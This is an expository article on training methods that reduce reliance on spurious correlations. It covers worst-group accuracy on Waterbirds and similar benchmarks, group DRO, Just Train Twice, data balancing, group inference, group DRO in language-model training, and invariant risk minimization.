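# Methods for training models that do not rely on spurious correlations

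## Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model trained to distinguish them can get most photographs right from the ground alone, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers also call this failure shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

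*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts how networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis even though they had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

The hospital marker is a spurious feature, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A core feature, such as the state of the lungs in this example, is part of the task itself.

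### How ordinary training comes to use a spurious feature

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gets an example badly wrong. ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

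A model trained to minimize average loss can use any feature that lowers it, whether core or spurious. When several features would work, neural networks tend to rely on the one that is easiest to fit, which is known as simplicity bias. For example, a background texture is often easier to fit than the shape of an animal.

The few cows on beaches do not always stop the model from relying on grass, even though it must classify them correctly to bring the loss down to zero and grass does not help it do so. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy problem in which such exceptions do not help. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The core feature alone would separate the two classes with an error rate of about one in $10^{11}$. The spurious feature is less reliable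 (its correlation with the class is 0.8), but its scale is four times larger, so the model learns it sooner.

ERM uses the spurious feature to fit the majority of examples and noise to fit the exceptions. When there are more noise features than training examples, some combination of them distinguishes each exception from the other training examples, so the model can memorize it. Training error reaches zero even though the model makes little use of the core feature. The model then misclassifies new exceptions because their noise is different.

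### Waterbirds

Photographs are messier than this, so it helps to have a dataset in which the strength of the correlation is known exactly. The usual choice is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which includes a pixel-level outline of every bird, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

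In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The validation set (used to choose settings) and the test set split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds.

A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which are small and do not follow the correlation. The last column below gives an ERM model's test accuracy in each group, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

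| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Classifier that uses only the background | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all right | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all right | 96.3% |

(Anyone who looks these counts up should be careful. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and Idrissi and colleagues print the same four numbers with the two kinds of bird exchanged. The group of 56 is waterbirds on land, according to the people who built the dataset.)

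A classifier that ignores the bird could predict "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land. It would classify 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%), but it would get all 240 minority images wrong.

### Why the average hides the failure

Write $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, and $L_g$ for the average loss within that group:

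$$L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

The average loss that ERM minimizes is then a weighted sum over the groups, while the worst-group loss is simply the largest of the group losses:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 examples, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose just 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

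A new test set from the same source as the training data does not reveal whether a model relies on a spurious correlation, because it contains the same correlation in the same proportions. Delzer and Bender point out that the same problem affects model selection, because the shortcut works just as well on the validation data and performance drops only once the model is used somewhere else.

A real network does better than the background-only classifier, though not by as much as its average suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. We would expect a drop from 100% in training to 60% in testing within a single group if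 the network had largely memorized the exceptions, as in the toy problem. After only one epoch, the same kind of network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the background-only classifier's scores. The network seems to learn the background first and something about the birds later.

The 97.3% average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use these weights because the test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, so a plain average over it would not reflect accuracy on data with the original skew. Many later papers do the same. With equal weights, the four ERM accuracies in the table above would average 85.4%.

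Kirichenko and colleagues varied the share of birds shown on a matching background and trained the same type of network on each version of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when 50% of the birds had matching backgrounds, 73.8% at the usual 95%, and 38.4% at 100%. The 50% and 95% versions used the same birds, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the backgrounds.

### Why ERM baselines differ

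The last of those experiments gave ERM 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had found. Most later papers quote between 73% and 75%, but the full range is much wider. The figures at the low end come from runs that Sagawa and colleagues deliberately kept from fitting the training data. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) reports a figure near the top for ERM with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) provides a recent figure.

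| Source | How the ERM model was trained and chosen | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 epochs, standard settings | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Penalty and stopping point with the best worst-group validation accuracy | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Settings and stopping point with the best worst-group validation accuracy | 72.6% |
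| Kirichenko and colleagues | 100 epochs, random crops and flips, no early stopping | 74.9% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Random crops and flips, stopping point with the best plain validation accuracy | 74.9% |
| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* | Data augmentation | 80.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Best of 50 random settings by worst-group validation accuracy | 85.5% |

Tuning and early stopping explain part of the difference in reported worst-group accuracy. This accuracy rises and falls during training, so a researcher who keeps the best checkpoint will report a higher number than one who trains to the end. Trying many hyperparameter settings and keeping the best also raises the reported number, which is how plain ERM reaches 85.5%.

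It can't be the whole explanation, however, because Sagawa and colleagues also tuned with early stopping and gained only 3.7 points. Liu and colleagues selected the same learning rate and weight penalty as Sagawa's standard run, yet their result was about nine points above Sagawa's tuned figure. One visible difference is that Liu and colleagues used batches of 64 images rather than 128. Kirichenko and colleagues used batches of 32 and no early stopping. Smaller batches make training noisier, which may discourage memorization a little, but when Kirichenko and colleagues compared batches of 32 and 64, the smaller ones gained only one to four points, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

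Worst-group accuracy is clearly sensitive to the choice of setting. Across the eight settings that Kirichenko and colleagues tried, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. Average accuracy alone would therefore have given little reason to prefer one setting to another.

Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, which identify each validation example's group and are not needed for ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues found that without these labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points, averaged over four benchmarks. Roder and Schweighofer reached 74.9% on Waterbirds using plain validation accuracy, but Waterbirds is a favorable test of this approach. If half of the validation birds are on the "wrong" background, plain accuracy already gives the minority groups a lot of weight. With a validation set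 as skewed as the training set, it would be much less useful for detecting poor performance on those groups.

So a gain over ERM means little unless one knows which ERM baseline it is measured against. A method that reaches 86% is 26 points ahead of one baseline in the table and level with another. It is safer to compare methods within a single paper than across papers.

Large general-purpose models that were not trained on Waterbirds can also fail on these images. Roder and Schweighofer tested three. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 31.5% on the worst group, and the segmentation model SAM 3 scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and written instructions, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background and significantly worse otherwise. The background is probably not the only cause of CLIP's errors, since it classified only 60.0% of all the test images correctly and may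 simply be poor at sorting birds into these two categories.

### Three other benchmarks

Most of the methods are also tested on the same three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which often occurs with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity, such as female, Muslim or Black.

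Liu and colleagues' ERM models also show a gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA (95.6% and 47.2%), MultiNLI (82.4% and 67.9%) and CivilComments (92.6% and 57.4%). The gap is smallest on MultiNLI because negation words appear in only about 7% of its training pairs, so a model cannot reach high accuracy by relying on them alone. Idrissi and colleagues consider this correlation mild.

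### Three views of the remedy

Defining groups requires knowing the spurious feature. Sometimes researchers know only where each example came from, and then environments are a more natural way to divide the data. An environment is a part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as the X-rays from one hospital. A spurious correlation may be strong in one environment and weak in another.

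One view is that training should focus on the groups where the model fails, either by minimizing the worst-group loss directly (group DRO) or by giving extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong (Just Train Twice). Invariant risk minimization is based on the view that a model should learn only features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. A third view is that ordinary training already learns the core features well enough that only the last layer, the linear classifier that weighs the learned features, needs to be retrained, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group.

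## Training for the groups where the model fails

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the worst-group loss instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large neural networks. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

### From the worst mixture of groups to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization in general looks for the parameters that do best under the least favorable test distribution in some set $\mathcal{Q}$:

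$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$$

The choice of set matters a lot. If it contains every distribution within a large distance of the training data, the model has to prepare for test data that would never occur. Group DRO allows only the proportions of the groups to change. A test distribution is then a mixture that gives group $g$ a weight $q_g$, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the loss on it is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight is on one group. The worst mixture is therefore just the worst group:

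$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

A model with a low worst-group loss will have a low average loss however the group proportions change, even if the test set contains only waterbirds on land. This argument applies only to mixtures of groups that appear in the training data.

### How the algorithm shifts weight

One way to minimize the worst-group loss is to train at each step on the group whose loss is highest. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind could be unstable. Theirs keeps a weight for every group and moves the weights gradually, by a rule known as exponentiated gradient ascent. In batch form, each step multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the model on the reweighted loss:

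$$q_g^{(t)}=\frac{q_g^{(t-1)}e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h^{(t-1)}e^{\eta L_h}}\qquad\qquad \theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g^{(t)}\,\nabla L_g(\theta^{(t-1)})$$

Here $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose that the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, that $\eta=1$, and that the losses are as follows.

| Group | Loss | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | Old weight | New weight |
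|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 2.460 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The exponentials add up to 8.106, and dividing each by this sum gives the new weights. Waterbirds on land now have 41% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. With the ERM weights, the average loss would be only 0.17, so the model would seem almost fully trained.

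The weights carry over from step to step. If the losses never changed, waterbirds on land would have 56% of the weight after two steps and 95% after ten. In practice, the loss on this group falls as the model trains on it, and another group may then have the highest loss. Step sizes used in practice are also smaller (Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1).

The practical version works with small batches and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but the algorithm worked well in their experiments.

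### Why group DRO needs regularization

A network that fits every training example, as the 300-epoch ERM model did on Waterbirds, has a training loss close to zero on every group, so it is already optimal for both ERM and group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularization, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They tried a much stronger penalty on large weights (1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, instead of the usual 0.0001) and, separately, stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

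| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

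With standard regularization, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher, possibly because a network can fit the training data in many ways and the two methods found different solutions.

A strongly penalized network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. ERM fit the small groups poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on the Waterbirds training data itself, while group DRO reached 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Its average accuracy was modestly lower than ERM's, at 93.5% versus 95.8% on CelebA.

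Some gap remained, and it was larger for small groups. In the penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The constant $C$ is tuned. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore continues to focus on the small group after its loss has fallen to the level of the others. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Adding the same terms to ERM would have no effect on training, because they would sum to a constant.

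### Whether fixed weights would do as well

A simpler approach gives each group a fixed weight, usually by drawing training examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this upweighting with ERM and group DRO, tuning the penalty and stopping point for each method.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
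| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed upweighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Weighting groups equally does not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are easier to fit than others.

Other fixed weights might do better. If the loss is convex, there is always a set of weights for which the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points. In a simplified version of their example, one setting of the model has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, another has the reverse, and a third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks the third setting. Its weighted loss is always 0.6, but at least one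 of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less for any weights, so training with fixed weights never picks it. This cannot happen with a convex loss, because a setting halfway between the first two would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points.

### Just Train Twice

Labeling every training example by group is expensive. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, uses the mistakes of a first model instead. In the first stage, it trains an ordinary ERM model $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, called the error set $E$. In the second stage, it trains a new model with each of those examples counted $\lambda$ times:

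$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}\qquad\qquad \min_\theta\ \ \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Networks tend to learn the spurious feature first, so a model stopped early in training should get the majority groups right and the minority groups wrong. If the first stage runs too long, the model memorizes the minority examples too, and no errors are left to form the error set. On Waterbirds, a first stage of 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

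| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO without using any group labels in training.

However, the error set differs somewhat from what the explanation suggests. Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training set. Multiplying the enrichment by the group's share of the training set gives its share of the error set.

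| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 26.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 52.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1.5% |

About half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to label imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so an early model tends to predict "landbird" and misclassifies some waterbirds even on water. Waterbirds on either background make up 72% of the error set, so JTT works partly by balancing the classes.

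Including waterbirds on water in the error set improves worst-group accuracy, which fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

### Simple balancing as a competitor

If JTT works partly because it balances classes, then balancing them directly might work as well. Idrissi and colleagues tested two simple methods, reweighting and subsampling, each applied to either classes or groups. Reweighting draws examples so that every class (or group) appears equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every class (or group) is as small as the smallest. They tuned all four variants the same way as ERM, using group labels in the validation set.

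| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
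| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Class reweighting matched or beat JTT on three datasets and trailed it by 0.3 points on the fourth. It is also simpler and takes about half the training time. The most surprising result is that group subsampling scored higher than group DRO on Waterbirds, even though it keeps only 56 images per group, or 224 of 4,795.

Group DRO has the higher average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO averages 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for MultiNLI's mild correlation. Subsampling would discard about 96% of the training pairs there to remove a correlation that affects few of them, while group DRO can adjust its weights as needed.

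Subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularized models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting. Theory for linear models offers an explanation. Without regularization, logistic regression on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. Reweighting those examples doesn't move the boundary, but removing some of them does. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for maximum-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size can lower worst-group error.

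### Choosing settings without group labels

JTT uses no group labels in training, but the results above relied on them in validation to tune the method. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below the worst-group accuracy of ERM tuned with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tends to select weaker penalties and longer training, which let the model memorize the exceptions.

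JTT may need only a few group labels for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% with 119 labeled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Other methods also depend on these labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for JTT.

A better selection rule can recover much of this loss. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. On six of the datasets, the paper compared rules for when to stop training. Stopping at the best average accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below what the ideal stopping point gave. The gap fell to 1.8 points when training stopped at the best accuracy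 on the worst class, a rule that requires only ordinary labels.

This rule can miss failing groups. On data with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background would score 95% on both waterbirds and landbirds, so its worst-class accuracy would not reveal the groups where it fails. The rule works when a failing group lowers the accuracy of its whole class.

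The main SubpopBench results assume that group labels are missing in both training and validation. Methods designed to use group labels then use class labels instead, so the "GroupDRO" score of 73.1% on Waterbirds does not measure how well group DRO works with real group labels. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 64.3% for class resampling and 64.5% for the class version of group DRO. JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA (48.3% against 57.6%) and CivilComments (51.0% against 63.2%). The two best averages, just over 66%, came from methods that retrain the final classifier.

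Yang and colleagues found consistent gains only where the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. The methods helped little when some kinds of input were rare but not tied to a label, and not at all when the test data contained kinds of input absent from training. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive predictions were wrong, which would cause more false alarms in medical diagnosis.

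### Inferring the groups

JTT's error set is a rough guess at the minority groups, and researchers have looked for better ways to identify them. GEORGE clusters the features of an ERM model. XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data and finds each network's confident mistakes on the half it was not trained on. ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which pixels influenced each prediction.

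Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the guess into the network itself. Their network sorts the training examples of each class into an "easy" branch if it classifies them correctly and a "hard" branch if it does not, trains a separate classifier for each branch, and repeats. They also calculate how good a guess based on errors should be. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that follow the spurious correlation, and suppose that the model's prediction departs from the spurious feature with probability $\epsilon$. Then the minority share of the errors is

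$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this comes to 72%. On Waterbirds, minority examples made up only 46% of JTT's error set. Label imbalance, which the formula leaves out, probably explains much of the difference. In Garg and colleagues' network, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land.

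These error-based guesses all require stopping training at the right moment, before the model memorizes its exceptions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses the memorization instead, on the idea that a slight change to an image should change a memorized prediction. Kumar trained a network to convergence, blurred each training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because the majority groups are so large, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were from minority groups.

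Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained with the four groups balanced. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The result is promising, but it comes from one run on one dataset with one blur strength, and the ERM baseline is low.

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the images and fine-tunes an image generator to produce more examples of the rare clusters. It uses the generated images for training and for building a balanced validation set. The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the ERM figure that each paper reports.

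| Method | Source | Group labels used | ERM | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Training and validation | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Group subsampling | Idrissi and colleagues | Training and validation | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | Validation | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| Easy and hard branches | Garg and colleagues | None | 63.3% | 88.0% |
| Clusters and generated images | Luo and colleagues | None | 73.2% | 89.5% |
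| Blur test | Kumar | None | 57.3% | 80.8% |

Methods without group labels now come close to group DRO on this benchmark. Higher scores are possible with validation labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report 93.1% in *ProME*, but they use those labels to fit the final classifier as well as to choose it.

### Group DRO in language models

Developers of language models have applied group DRO to a different problem, dividing training among subjects or levels of difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped math problems by how often the model had recently solved them and gave more weight to groups with high losses. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% higher, respectively,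 in relative terms than with a standard method that treats all problems equally.

Group DRO multiplies the previous weights at each step, so one extreme loss affects every later step, which can cause problems when losses are noisy. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate three expert models, in mathematics, code and following instructions, and used plain group DRO to divide the training among them. The worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps, often because of noise. A brief spike in the code loss raised the weight on code from 0.30 to 0.56, where it stayed until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst subject.

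Chen and colleagues addressed this by limiting the effect of spikes, recalculating the weights from scratch at each update and comparing each subject with its own best past performance. Their version ranked first on most of six benchmarks. DoReMi, a 2023 method that uses group DRO to choose the mix of pretraining data, faces similar noise. Its weights can swing widely because pretraining typically uses each text only once, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026). In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group DRO lowered the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but a version with bounded weights cut the average group's loss by a further 34.4%.

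## Learning only what holds across environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues divide the training data into environments rather than groups. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. If we keep the two countries' photographs separate, we can see that the link between cows and grass varies in strength, while a cow's shape predicts the label equally well in both. Arjovsky and colleagues treat such variation as the sign of a spurious correlation. They object to shuffling the photographs together because it destroys this evidence and leaves only a strong link between cows and grass.

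### A cause and an effect

Their first example has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a number $Y$ to predict:

$$X_1\leftarrow\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal N(0,1)$$

$X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

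| Inputs | Coefficient | Formula | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | on $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | on $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | on $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Both | on $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. It is much less accurate in training, with a mean squared error of 10 or 20, compared with just under 1 for the regression on both inputs. But $X_2$ may stop depending on $Y$ in a new environment. If something fixed $X_2$ at one million there, a coefficient of 0.9 on $X_2$ would put the predictions off by about 900,000, while the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ would be unaffected.

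### Why worst-case training does not find the cause

Group DRO could treat each environment as a group and minimize the larger of the two errors. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, such a solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. In the example, every choice of weights leaves $X_2$ with a large coefficient, because its coefficient is large in both environments. With equal weights, the best coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.94. Worst-case training gives a slightly worse coefficient of 0.95, because no linear rule has a smaller error when $\sigma^2=20$ than when $\sigma^2=10$, so it fits the environment with $\sigma^2=20$ alone.

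Worst-case training therefore only interpolates. Its solution works for variances between 10 and 20, while the rule based on $X_1$ works for any variance.

This objection is weaker against group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues use it, because a mixture of their groups can reverse the correlation, whereas a mixture of environments cannot if the correlation has the same direction in all of them. The advantage of using environments is that nobody has to label the spurious feature.

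### From invariance to a penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. The representation yields an invariant predictor if a single $w$ is optimal in every environment. For squared and cross-entropy loss, this means that examples with the same features have the same average label in every environment where those features occur. Writing $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, the objective is

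$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in two steps.

They first replace the constraints with a penalty for how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier is a poor penalty because it can jump. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$. As $c$ shrinks toward zero, the least-squares coefficient on $cX_2$ grows without bound, so the penalty goes to infinity, even though it should be zero at $c=0$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ has no such jump, and for a convex loss it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

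The second step fixes $w$. Doubling $w$ and halving $\Phi$ leaves every prediction unchanged, and training could exploit this freedom to shrink the penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. Since $\Phi$ can absorb any change in $w$, Arjovsky and colleagues set $w$ to the number 1 and never train it. $\Phi(x)$ is then the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

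The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

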